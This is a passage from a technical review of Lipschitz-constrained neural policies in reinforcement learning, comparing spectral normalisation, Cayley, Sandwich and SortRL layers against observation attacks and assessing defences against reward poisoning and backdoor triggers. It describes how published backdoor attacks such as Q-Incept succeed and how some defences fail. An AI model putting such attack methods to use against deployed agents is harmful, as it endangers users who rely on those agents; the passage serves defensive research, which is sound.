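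The earlier two-layer network has a true Lipschitz constant of 4, but the product of its spectral norms is 16, so layer-by-layer normalisation would need L = 16 to allow its weights. With this freedom, a single Sandwich layer can represent the same network with L = 4, by setting A and B to I/√2 and Ψ to diag(0.5, 2).

This probably explains why Cayley networks scored lower and were easier to defeat than Sandwich networks even though they used more of their bound at L = 10, since steepness helps only if the network can be steep where the task requires it.

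A control study gives some independent support. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained controllers from known equations of motion instead of rewards, then proved from which states each controller keeps the system within a safe region. For a pendulum, that region covered 59.5 percent of the state space with spectral normalisation, 61.3 percent with Cayley layers and 73.8 percent with Sandwich layers. For a cart balancing a pole, it covered 5.3 to 5.4 percent with all three. How much the choice of layer matters can therefore depend heavily on the task.

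Cayley and Sandwich layers need a matrix inverse whenever the weights change, which takes more computation than a round of power iteration. After training, the user can convert either kind of network to ordinary layers, so choosing actions takes no extra computation.

### Spectral normalisation on a walking robot

*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that a policy can learn in simulation to walk with torques that change abruptly many times a second. Real motors can't follow such commands, so the robot shakes. An existing remedy, penalising the policy's gradient, takes a lot of memory.

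Their robot, TOCABI, is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. The policy sends torques to 12 leg joints 250 times a second. Shin and colleagues normalised every layer of the actor and multiplied the last layer by a constant, which sets L. They trained with PPO on three seeds and tested each method in 1,000 simulated environments:

| Method | Change in torque per step | Velocity tracking error |
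|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 27.4 | 0.0037 |
| Penalties in the reward | 18.3 | 0.0040 |
| Gradient penalty | 9.8 | 0.0042 |
| Spectral normalisation, constant 0.2 | 9.3 | 0.0039 |

The paper labels the last column "task return", but the column measures error, so lower is better. The differences in that column are tiny compared with the spread between runs. Spectral normalisation matched the smoothness of the gradient penalty and used 12.1 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 19.0. The lower memory use allowed twice as many simulated robots to run at once, which sped up learning.

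On the real robot, the unconstrained policy vibrated and failed to walk. With either the gradient penalty or spectral normalisation, the robot walked stably without visible vibration. However, spectral normalisation had a drawback that had not appeared in simulation: its tracking error was 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the gradient penalty in the three five-second walking tests.

The workable range was also narrow. With a constant of 1.0 the torque changes more than doubled, and with 0.1 the policy failed to learn. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, had a similar problem with a gradient penalty on another humanoid, and set the policy's limit at 2.0 because anything much lower made the robot unstable. To address this, they give each direction its own limit, so that the robot can yield to a push in one direction and stay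 stiff in another. They enforce these limits with a penalty, which doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within them.

### Reconciling the robot with Pong

Shin and colleagues wanted smooth torques and never attacked the robot's observations, so their success is not evidence that the policy resists attack. It does show that a fully normalised policy can learn a hard task, which the Pong policies failed to do when the bounds were tight.

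A smooth policy suits walking because similar postures usually need similar torques. In Pong, however, moving the ball by a few pixels can reverse the correct action while barely changing the 28,224-number input.

Depth may also have contributed. The robot's actor has three weight matrices and CleanRL's standard Atari network has five. If a signal falls to a third of its size at each layer, 3.7 percent of it remains after three layers and 0.4 percent after five.

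The way PPO picks discrete actions could be another cause. It turns scores into probabilities and draws an action at random, so small scores make the actions almost equally likely. For one of two actions to have a 99 percent probability, its score must be about 4.6 higher than the other's. Giving the other action a 99 percent probability at a different input means changing the score difference by 9.2, which is possible only if the slope times the distance between the two inputs is at least 9.2/√2, or 6.5. With the slope of 1.14 found at L = 5, the inputs would have to be at least 5.7 apart. This limit did not apply to the robot's actor, because it outputs the average torque command directly and Shin and colleagues fixed the randomness around it.

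The robot also trained on about 2.6 billion samples, far more than the default 10 million steps in CleanRL's Atari code, so a slow-learning network had time to catch up.

No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. A simple first test on Pong would be to multiply the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If a policy with a tight bound then learned to win, the size of the scores was the obstacle. The multiplication would increase the margin and L by the same factor, so it would not change their ratio, which determines how easily an attacker can change the chosen action.

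### Training for a wide margin

SortRL avoids the problem of small scores by always taking the action with the highest score and training for a wide margin. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built it from layers that limit changes in the ℓ∞ norm, which suits per-pixel attacks. Each unit adds its own offsets to the inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and forms a weighted sum with fixed weights. If no input changes by more than 0.1, no sorted value does either, and the output stays within the same limit because the weights never add up to more than 1.

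The whole network therefore has L = 1 in this norm, so the chosen action can't change under any disturbance smaller than half the margin between the two highest scores. If those scores are 0.30 and 0.26, the action stays the same as long as every pixel changes by less than 0.02, or about 5/255.

These layers are hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning, because each needs a running estimate of its average output, which keeps shifting as the agent's data change. Nie and colleagues instead train an ordinary agent first, record its choices (in 100,000 states for the video games), and then train the SortRL network to copy them. The loss initially favours agreement with the ordinary agent and gradually puts more weight on widening the margin.

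The table compares SortRL with DQN, its teacher. The attack changes each pixel by up to 5/255, and the last column is the share of actions that no change of up to 1/255 can alter.

| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | SortRL, clean | SortRL, attacked | Certified at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 99.94% |
| Road Runner | 43,390 | 0 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
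| Pong | 21.0 | −20.9 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,326 | 0 | 1,324 | 1,318 | 99.69% |

The constraint caused essentially no loss of clean performance in these games and a small loss in two simpler control tasks, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. On Road Runner under the same attack, the best earlier method scored 31,545.

The rewards at 5/255 were measured against one attack, whereas the certificates cover every attack but only up to 1/255. SortRL also needs a good teacher and works only with discrete actions.

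The policy trained by Nie and colleagues achieved a perfect Pong score, which suggests that a tight bound need not rule out good play. The policyolearns by copying a teacher, so it doesn't need to explore, and because it picks the action with the highest score, the action scores don't need to be large. Nie and colleagues changed the layers, the norm and the training method together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

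### From a bound on the policy to a bound on reward

A guarantee about reward would be more useful than one about actions. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, derive one for any policy with a known Lipschitz constant. For a policy that chooses actions at random, the largest possible loss of value is

R / (1 − γ)² × K × d,

where R is the largest reward per step, d is the size of the disturbance and K is the most that the action probabilities can change per unit of disturbance. (They measure that change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which is never more than 1.) For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, the factor in front depends on how sharply the rewards and the environment's responses can change.

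The guarantee is very loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 10,000, while the value of a state can't exceed 100. To guarantee that an attack reduces the value by no more than a tenth of that maximum, K × d has to be at most 0.001. In their test on CartPole, a task with two actions, the network's target bound was 10 and the disturbance 0.1. Their conversion formula gives K = 20, so the limit on the loss is 20,000, which guarantees nothing because it is far above the maximum value of 100.

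The constraint still helped in practice. Wu and colleagues trained networks to copy expert demonstrations, without using rewards, and penalised a network whenever the product of its layers' ℓ∞ norms exceeded a target. "Attacked" is the lowest average reward under three kinds of disturbance.

| Task | Target bound | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Constrained, clean | Constrained, attacked |
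|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 889 | 3,330 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 4,378 | 1,394 | 4,370 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 2,348 | 5,313 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 186 | 473 | 207 |

Clean reward fell by about 2 percent at most, and the gain under attack ranged from 11 percent on CartPole to 63 percent on Walker2D. The results varied a lot between episodes, especially on Walker2D. As on Pong, a bound that was too small lowered clean reward, and one that was too large left the policy no better than an ordinary network.

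### What certified actions do not promise about an episode

If the agent's action is certified in every state it can reach, an attack cannot change its actions or its total reward. But a certified share of 99.69 percent, as in Bank Heist, leaves about three uncertified actions in every 1,000. If an attacker changes one of them, the game can move into states that the original measurement did not cover, where the certified share may be much lower.

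With continuous actions, the bound allows a small error at every step, and these errors can build up. Suppose each disturbed action pushes a robot 0.01 off balance, and the imbalance grows by 5 percent per step unless the policy corrects it. After 100 uncorrected steps, the robot is off by about 26, compared with 1 if the errors simply added up. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that disturbances compound in reinforcement learning but not in supervised learning.

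Other methods certify the total reward directly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several, including CROP, policy smoothing and ReCePS. A common approach is to add random noise to every observation, run many episodes and calculate a lower bound on the average reward under attack. The limit on the attack, called its budget, usually covers the whole episode. An ℓ2 budget of 1 lets an attacker change the observation by 0.1 at each of 100 steps, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. Making the same change at each of 1,000 steps would need a budget of about 3.2, so a certificate for a budget of 1 doesn't cover it.

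Li and colleagues found that training an agent to be more averse to risk raised its certified reward at first, then lowered it as the policy became too cautious.

The noise also lowers performance when there is no attack. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), adding it to policies that guide a group of agents cut their attack-free success rate to about 65 percent. The researchers therefore deployed the policies without noise, so the certificate did not apply to them.

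None of these guarantees covers a change in the environment itself. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) tests spectral normalisation in an encoder, a network that gives the policy a summary of the environment's physics. On the simulated robot Ant, spectral normalisation did well in familiar conditions but poorly with unfamiliar damping or a damaged body.

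## Judging whether a constraint protects against poisoned training

A Lipschitz bound offers no general protection against poisoning, because poisoning changes the weights. The bound can rule out some backdoor triggers, since a trigger must act through the trained network's input, but it rarely rules out visible ones. Only experiments can show whether the constraints also make backdoors harder to learn, and one study found small and inconsistent effects.

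### What the attacker can change

| Attacker's access | Typical opening | What a limit on the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | User feedback, or a simulator from an untrusted source | Limit the size of predicted values, but not their order |
| Observations during training | A tampered sensor | Limit the agent's later response to a small trigger |
| Stored data | A shared dataset or replay buffer | The same for small triggers, but nothing against false actions or outcomes |
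| Finished weights | An agent downloaded from a third party | Only what the recipient can check on the weights received |

Backdoor attacks usually rely on access to both observations and rewards. An attacker who only wants the agent to perform badly may need access to just one.

The share of data that an attacker has poisoned depends on whether one counts steps or episodes. In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) separate tampering during data collection from tampering afterwards. In a dataset of 1,000 episodes with 200 steps each, changing one step after collection affects one step in 200,000. Changing the first step of an episode during collection can alter everything that follows in that episode, so they count the whole episode as poisoned, or one episode in 1,000.

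A constraint protects least against an attacker who has the finished weights, because the constraint is part of the training code. The attacker can retrain the agent with their own code and leave the constraint out. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that removing weight clipping has a negligible effect on such retraining. They expect that removing spectral normalisation would usually damage the agent, but a user should not rely on that. Recomputing L from the weights received is safer, because a correctly calculated bound holds regardless of who trained the network or on what data.

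### When a bound rules out a trigger

Take a network that gives each action a score. A trigger of size d moves the whole vector of scores by at most Ld. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount x, which moves the vector by √2 · x. So x is at most Ld/√2, and the gap shrinks by at most 2x, or √2 · L · d. If the preferred action leads by a margin m, the trigger can change the agent's choice only if

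√2 · L · d ≥ m.

(The earlier limit of 2Ld was looser because it assumed only that each score, taken separately, could move by Ld.)

Suppose that m = 5, that pixels run from 0 to 1, and that the trigger is a patch of 5 by 5 pixels that each change by the full range. Its size is √25 = 5, so only a bound below 5/(√2 · 5), or about 0.71, excludes the flip. The table gives the same calculation for other triggers:

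| Trigger | Size d | Bound that excludes a flip at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, full range | 1 | Below 3.5 |
| 5 × 5 patch in one frame | 5 | Below 0.71 |
| The same patch in all four frames of an Atari input | 10 | Below 0.35 |
| Every pixel of an Atari input, by 1/255 | 0.66 | Below 5.4 |

The tightest bound that Barbara and colleagues tried on Pong was 5. It would have to be about seven times smaller to rule out the patch in one frame, yet even at 5 the agent with spectral normalisation lost almost every point. Weight clipping rules out almost no triggers. With the bound of about 4,200 calculated earlier for a small clipped policy network, the guarantee does not cover even a trigger of size 0.001.

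A larger margin would also help, but training provides little incentive for one. With L = 5, the preferred action's margin would have to exceed 35 to be safe from the patch. In a PPO agent with two actions, a margin of 5 already gives the preferred action a probability of 99.3 percent, so a larger margin would barely raise it.

A bound slightly too loose to block a backdoor can still weaken it. With L = 1, the patch can shift the gap by up to 7.1, which turns a lead of 5 into a deficit of 2.1 and gives the attacker's action a probability of at most 89 percent. For that action to lead by 5, the gap must shift by 10, which requires an L of at least 1.41.

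The task limits how much further the bound can be tightened. Suppose the correct action in a game reverses when a ball of two pixels moves clear of its old position. Four pixels change by 1, so the two screens are a distance of 2 apart. To prefer the right action by m on both screens, the network must be able to shift the gap between the two actions' scores by 2m over that distance. Its bound must then allow a shift of 5m over a distance of 5, so the patch can turn a lead of m into a deficit of 4m, whatever the value of m. One bound on the whole network therefore can't exclude triggers larger than the smallest change to which the agent has to respond, unless the agent's lead is far smaller in choices that depend on the ball than in all others.

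A bound is better suited to faint triggers, since an agent may never need to respond to a change of 1/255 in every pixel. But a trigger can be inconspicuous without being faint. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) tested a backdoor in Breakout whose trigger was a missing brick. The gap looks like ordinary game content, although the game's rules make it practically impossible in that position.

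If √2 · L · d exceeds m, the bound does not rule out a flip, but the network may still not respond to the trigger at all.

### Why poisoned rewards are different

A poisoned reward changes the target that the value network learns. After training, the agent may choose a bad action in normal states, without any trigger or disturbed input whose effect a bound could limit.

Inspecting the weights does not reveal the error. Suppose the last hidden layer of a driving agent outputs (3, 1), and the output layer has the row (0.8, 0.2) for braking and (0.1, 0.5) for accelerating. The scores are 2.6 and 0.8, so the agent brakes. Swapping the two rows gives 0.8 and 2.6, so it accelerates. The swap does not change the singular values, the largest weight or the Lipschitz constant, so if the first network satisfies a limit on weights or norms, the second does too.

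If a task lasts one step, an attacker can swap the rewards of two actions and the constraint will not make the wrong preference harder to learn than the right one. This holds when the starting weights and exploration treat the two actions alike, because each training run on the true rewards then has an equally likely counterpart on the poisoned rewards, with the two actions swapped. In longer tasks this symmetry is only partial, because the two actions also lead to different states.

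The amount of tampering needed in a longer task depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of a list of features. It gives a test for whether false rewards can make the policy the attacker wants strictly best in every state that policy visits, while leaving the policy's own rewards unchanged. If such rewards exist, the total tampering needed to force the policy can grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, it must grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against an agent with no defence.

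Their test limits the norm of the weights that define the false rewards to the maximum allowed for genuine ones, yet some tasks remain easy to attack. The limit applies to the rewards rather than to a neural network, so the result is only an analogy for spectral normalisation or clipping, but it supports the same conclusion as the exchanged rows.

Limits on the weights restrict how large a predicted value can become. The clipped tanh critic described earlier could not predict more than about 24. Suppose the true values of two actions are 10 and 8, and a false reward raises the training target for the second action to 1,000. An unconstrained critic would learn to predict roughly 10 and 1,000. The clipped critic might predict 10 and 24, which is less extreme but still ranks the wrong action first.

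### How reward clipping compares

Reward clipping limits each reward before it enters the target. If genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, clipping to that range reduces a false reward of 1,000 to 1. The second action's target then rises from 8 to at most 9, so the agent still prefers the first action.

This protection is strongest where a choice has lasting consequences. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) gives the example of one action that ends the episode with no reward and another that earns 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.99, the second action is worth 99. A false reward within the normal range raises the first action's value from 0 to 1 at most, which is far too little to make it the preferred action.

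The more rewards an attacker can change, the further they can distort the values the agent learns. Adding 1 to every reward along a path raises the path's value by 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. Reward clipping therefore works best together with a limit on how much of the data an outsider can change.

Rathbun and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks on PPO agents in seven environments and kept all false rewards within the normal range. TrojDRL and SleeperNets are earlier attacks that depend mainly on false rewards, while Q-Incept also changes the actions in the stored data. The table gives the share of triggered states in which the agent took the action the attacker wanted, averaged over five seeds.

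| Environment | Steps poisoned | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.3% | 23% | 56% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 93% |
| Highway Merge (driving) | 10% | 1% | 2% | 62% |
| Safety Car (navigation) | 0.1% | 54% | 87% | 100% |

Both earlier attacks had success rates below 15 percent in four of the seven environments. The protection was unreliable even there, because in Frogger and Pacman the attacks succeeded 43 to 49 percent of the time when they poisoned only 0.1 percent of steps, well above their success rates at 0.3 percent. In Breakout, doing nothing for a few steps usually loses the agent little reward, so a small false reward is enough for an attack to succeed.

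Q-Incept succeeded because a false action in the stored data links the attacker's action to a good outcome that a different action produced. Every reward can still be within its normal range, and neither reward clipping nor a weight limit detects the false record.

Reward clipping is the better first defence when false rewards are the only threat, because it acts directly on the rewards and doesn't restrict the network. A range check can also warn of an attack. In Qbert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two earlier attacks produced values from about −5 to 6 when nothing limited them. Rejecting any reward outside the normal range would catch these without false alarms.

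### Agents trained on poisoned data with each constraint

Ma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained PPO agents on nine tasks, from balancing a pole to running as a simulated half-cheetah. They ran each combination of 47 backdoors and four attack methods on three seeds, with and without weight clipping, spectral normalisation and five other methods meant to prevent plasticity loss. The attacks poisoned at most 0.4 percent of the data.

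Attack success is the share of triggered steps on which the agent takes the attacker's action, or a close one if actions are continuous. The clean score measures performance without the trigger, where 0 matches a random policy and 1 reaches the target for the task. With no poisoning, the clean score averaged 0.989 without a constraint, 0.982 with clipping and 0.983 with spectral normalisation, so the constraints barely reduced performance on these tasks.

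The table covers both of the study's scenarios. The attacker either poisons an agent while it trains from scratch or continues training a finished agent. Each cell gives attack success, then the clean score.

| Tasks | No constraint | Weight clipping | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, classic control | 0.698 / 0.971 | 0.682 / 0.967 | 0.676 / 0.951 |
| From scratch, physics control | 0.608 / 0.965 | 0.587 / 0.984 | 0.533 / 0.962 |
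| From scratch, robots | 0.595 / 0.867 | 0.536 / 0.899 | 0.569 / 0.820 |
| Finished agent, classic control | 0.736 / 1.000 | 0.604 / 0.871 | 0.631 / 0.988 |
| Finished agent, physics control | 0.234 / 1.000 | 0.276 / 0.873 | 0.243 / 0.998 |
| Finished agent, robots | 0.178 / 0.745 | 0.096 / 0.544 | 0.157 / 0.565 |

For agents trained from scratch, both constraints lowered average attack success in all three groups, but by no more than 0.075. The reported spreads range from 0.06 to 0.25, and most are larger than 0.075. One of the six reductions, for clipping in physics control, is also in doubt because another table in the paper lists attack success for unconstrained agents there as 0.568, slightly lower than the figure with clipping.

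For finished agents, the most favourable result is spectral normalisation in classic control, where attack success fell by about 0.1 and the clean score by only 0.012. In the robot tasks, weight clipping nearly halved attack success but also cut the clean score from 0.745 to 0.544. An agent that learns everything less well also learns a backdoor less well, so the clipping result isn't evidence of protection against backdoors specifically.

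In physics control, clipping made finished agents worse in both respects. A separate test with one attack tried five clipping limits from 0.1 to 0.5. Attack success was between 0.24 and 0.31, compared with 0.18 without clipping, and the clean score fell from 1.00 to between 0.83 and 0.91. Ma and colleagues describe this as mitigation, presumably because the lower clean score makes the attack easier to notice. For someone using the agent, it means lower reward and a more effective trigger. (A further test, with the attack BadRL, lists under clipping the numbers that the main results give for a different method, so it can't resolve the matter.)

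The attack success rate can also mislead, because it doesn't subtract how often the agent would have taken the attacker's action anyway. Cart Pole has only two actions, push left and push right, and an unpoisoned agent uses each about half the time. A success rate of 0.7 is therefore much less alarming there than in a task with continuous actions.

### Why the constraints had some effect

Ma and colleagues found that a backdoor depended on a few unusually large weights. Clipping shrinks these weights, but it also shrinks weights used for the ordinary task, and the two sets then compete as the network relearns them. This would explain why clipping had a larger effect on finished agents, whose weights had already grown. During training from scratch, most weights stayed within the limits, and the network quickly rebuilt what clipping removed.

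The proposed explanation for spectral normalisation's effect concerns gradients. In an example without a constraint, the gradient from a triggered state was almost at right angles to the gradients from ordinary states, so learning the task barely disturbed the backdoor. With spectral normalisation, the gradients were almost parallel, so ordinary updates could interfere with the backdoor.

They attribute this to normalisation giving the smaller singular values more relative importance. Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value can't do that, since it leaves the ratios between the singular values unchanged. If the ratios did change, the cause must be how the constrained network trains.

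The effect can also reverse when an agent uses several methods together. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains towards weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. On finished robot agents, SAM alone raised attack success from 0.178 to 0.326. SAM with clipping and spectral normalisation raised it to 0.418, while the clean score rose from 0.745 to 0.915. This is especially bad for a user, because the agent performs well while its backdoor works more often.

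SAM has helped against another kind of poisoning. In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) added it to two algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset, and it consistently improved their performance when the data contained random or adversarial corruption. Such corruption lowers an agent's reward, whereas a successful backdoor leaves the ordinary reward high. A method that helps with one may make the other worse, so anyone who claims that a method protects against poisoning has to say which kind.

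The study does not test the trigger calculation. It reports neither L nor the margins between actions, so readers cannot tell whether any trigger was small enough for a bound to rule out. Some triggers were certainly large, such as one that makes the cart's position read −4.8, although Cart Pole ends an episode once the cart is 2.4 from the centre. The networks were also small, with hidden layers of 64 tanh units, and none of the main tasks used images.

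### Defences built for poisoned training

Several defences act more directly on the poisoned data or on the backdoor's effects. Vyas and colleagues, for example, monitor activations inside the policy network. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes in a small grid world with lava, then counted how many neurons left their usual range when the agent ran. The detector needs no example of the trigger. Its best version caught 92 percent of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3 percent of clean ones.

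Those false alarms matter if triggers are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, the detector raises about 30 false alarms for every genuine one. The detector could hand control to a person or a simpler safe policy, but a user who stopped the agent at every alarm would usually be stopping it when no trigger was present.

Other detection methods look for poisoned examples in the training data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that two of them, spectral signatures and activation clustering, missed a backdoor in an agent because the attacker had poisoned so little of the data. (Spectral signatures look for outliers among a network's features and have nothing to do with spectral normalisation.)

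Another approach is to clean the observations before the agent receives them. One such defence keeps only the patterns common in clean observations. It removed a white square from Breakout screens, but Vyas and colleagues found that it did not fill in the missing brick. When Rathbun and colleagues tested the same defence on Qbert, it reduced attack success to 18 percent while keeping the reward high, but no setting achieved both against an attacker who knew about the defence.

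Liu and colleagues offer a guarantee that does cover changes in the training data. They train with differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to the updates so that changing a limited amount of data can't greatly change the probability of any trained policy. If J is the expected reward after training on clean data, then the expected reward after poisoning is at least

e^(−ε) · (J − bδ),

where b is the highest possible total reward, and ε and δ measure how much the poisoning can change those probabilities. With ε = 0.69 and a negligible δ, the guarantee is half of J.

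Adding noise during training limits how much a change in the data changes the trained agent, much as a Lipschitz bound limits how much a change in the input changes a network's output. Liu and colleagues report that performance fell by no more than 50 percent with up to 7 percent of the data poisoned, compared with up to 0.008 percent in earlier work. That drop is measured from the reward of agents trained with the noise, so it leaves out any reward lost to the noise itself. If the noise lowers the clean reward from 100 to 60, a guarantee of keeping half guarantees a reward of 30.

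In federated training, many agents, some of which may be malicious, send updates to a central server. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, divide the agents into groups, train a separate policy in each, and choose every action by a vote among the policies. With 9 of 30 agents malicious, a single shared policy scored 101.4 on Cart Pole, even though the server used an aggregation rule designed to resist such updates. A vote among five policies trained with the same rule scored 500, the same as with no attack.

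The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. One malicious agent can spoil at most one of the five votes, so a unanimous choice is certain to stand only if there are no more than two malicious agents. With nine, much of the protection has to come from the aggregation rule inside each group, and plain averaging remained vulnerable even with the vote.

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) assume that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that forces the agent to adopt the attacker's chosen policy. The agent can then work out which true rewards could have produced the poisoned ones and plan for the worst of them. In a task with four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended agent's policy 0.03, and the best possible policy 0.34. (The paper's caption for this example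 gives the attacker's two scores in the wrong order.) The method applies to small tasks with finitely many states, and its guarantee depends on the attacker behaving as assumed.

### The experiment that is still missing

A convincing test has to separate the effect of the bound from two others: weaker learning and changed updates. It should include at least one game with image input and one robot with sensor readings. These conditions would cover the main possibilities:

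| Condition | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| No constraint | Baseline |
| Spectral normalisation on selected hidden layers | Tests common practice, which gives no bound on the whole network |
| Whole network bounded, at three values of L | Tests whether protection grows as the bound tightens |
| Weight clipping, at two values of κ | Tests limited weights with a very loose bound |
| No constraint, but a larger ε in Adam | Shows whether changed updates alone have the same effect |
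| Reward clipping without a weight limit | Tests the simpler defence |

The bounded networks should use Sandwich layers for image input, because spectral normalisation prevented learning on Pong at tight bounds. Every condition except the last should handle rewards the same way.

The researchers should choose the settings using clean runs alone. They could keep only settings whose clean reward is within 5 percent of the baseline, and fix them before any poisoned run. Without this step, an agent could appear safer just because it had learned less. If no tight bound meets the requirement, that is still a finding, because it means users would have to give up performance to get the protection.

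Each agent should then train on clean data, on data with a backdoor, and on data with false rewards but no trigger. The backdoor runs should include one backdoor designed by an attacker who doesn't know about the constraint and one designed by an attacker who does. Both attackers should have the same access and be allowed to poison the same share of the data. The defence that failed on Qbert shows why the test needs an attacker who knows about the constraint.

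For backdoors, the main measure should be how much more often the agent takes the attacker's action with the trigger than without it in the same states. This comparison removes the problem with two-action tasks. The study should also report the reward with and without the trigger, the finished network's L, and the share of states in which m exceeds √2 · L · d. A flip in any of those states would mean an error in calculating the bound. For false rewards, the measure should be the reward the agent earns under the true reward function.

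Three seeds per setting would be too few. If attack success varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15, similar to many of the spreads in Ma and colleagues' results, detecting a difference of 0.1 four times out of five takes about 36 seeds per condition. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 9. Testing the nine settings in the table on four kinds of training data and two tasks, with 36 seeds for each combination, would take 2,592 runs. That is fewer than the 9,024 cases in Ma and colleagues' main comparison, although runs with image input would take much longer.

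The result would favour the constraint if attack success fell by at least 0.1 at matched clean reward, fell further as L tightened, and stayed lower against the attacker who knew about the constraint. If a larger ε produced the same fall, the cause would be the changed updates. With 36 seeds the uncertainty is about 0.07 either way, so a measured fall of 0.02 would make a true fall of 0.1 unlikely and would count against the constraint.

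The exchanged-rows argument predicts that no weight limit will reliably help when false rewards are within the normal range. A clear benefit in both tasks would show that constrained training favours correct preferences in some way the argument does not account for. If a weight limit helped only against very large false rewards, the comparison with reward clipping would show whether it added anything beyond what clipping provides.
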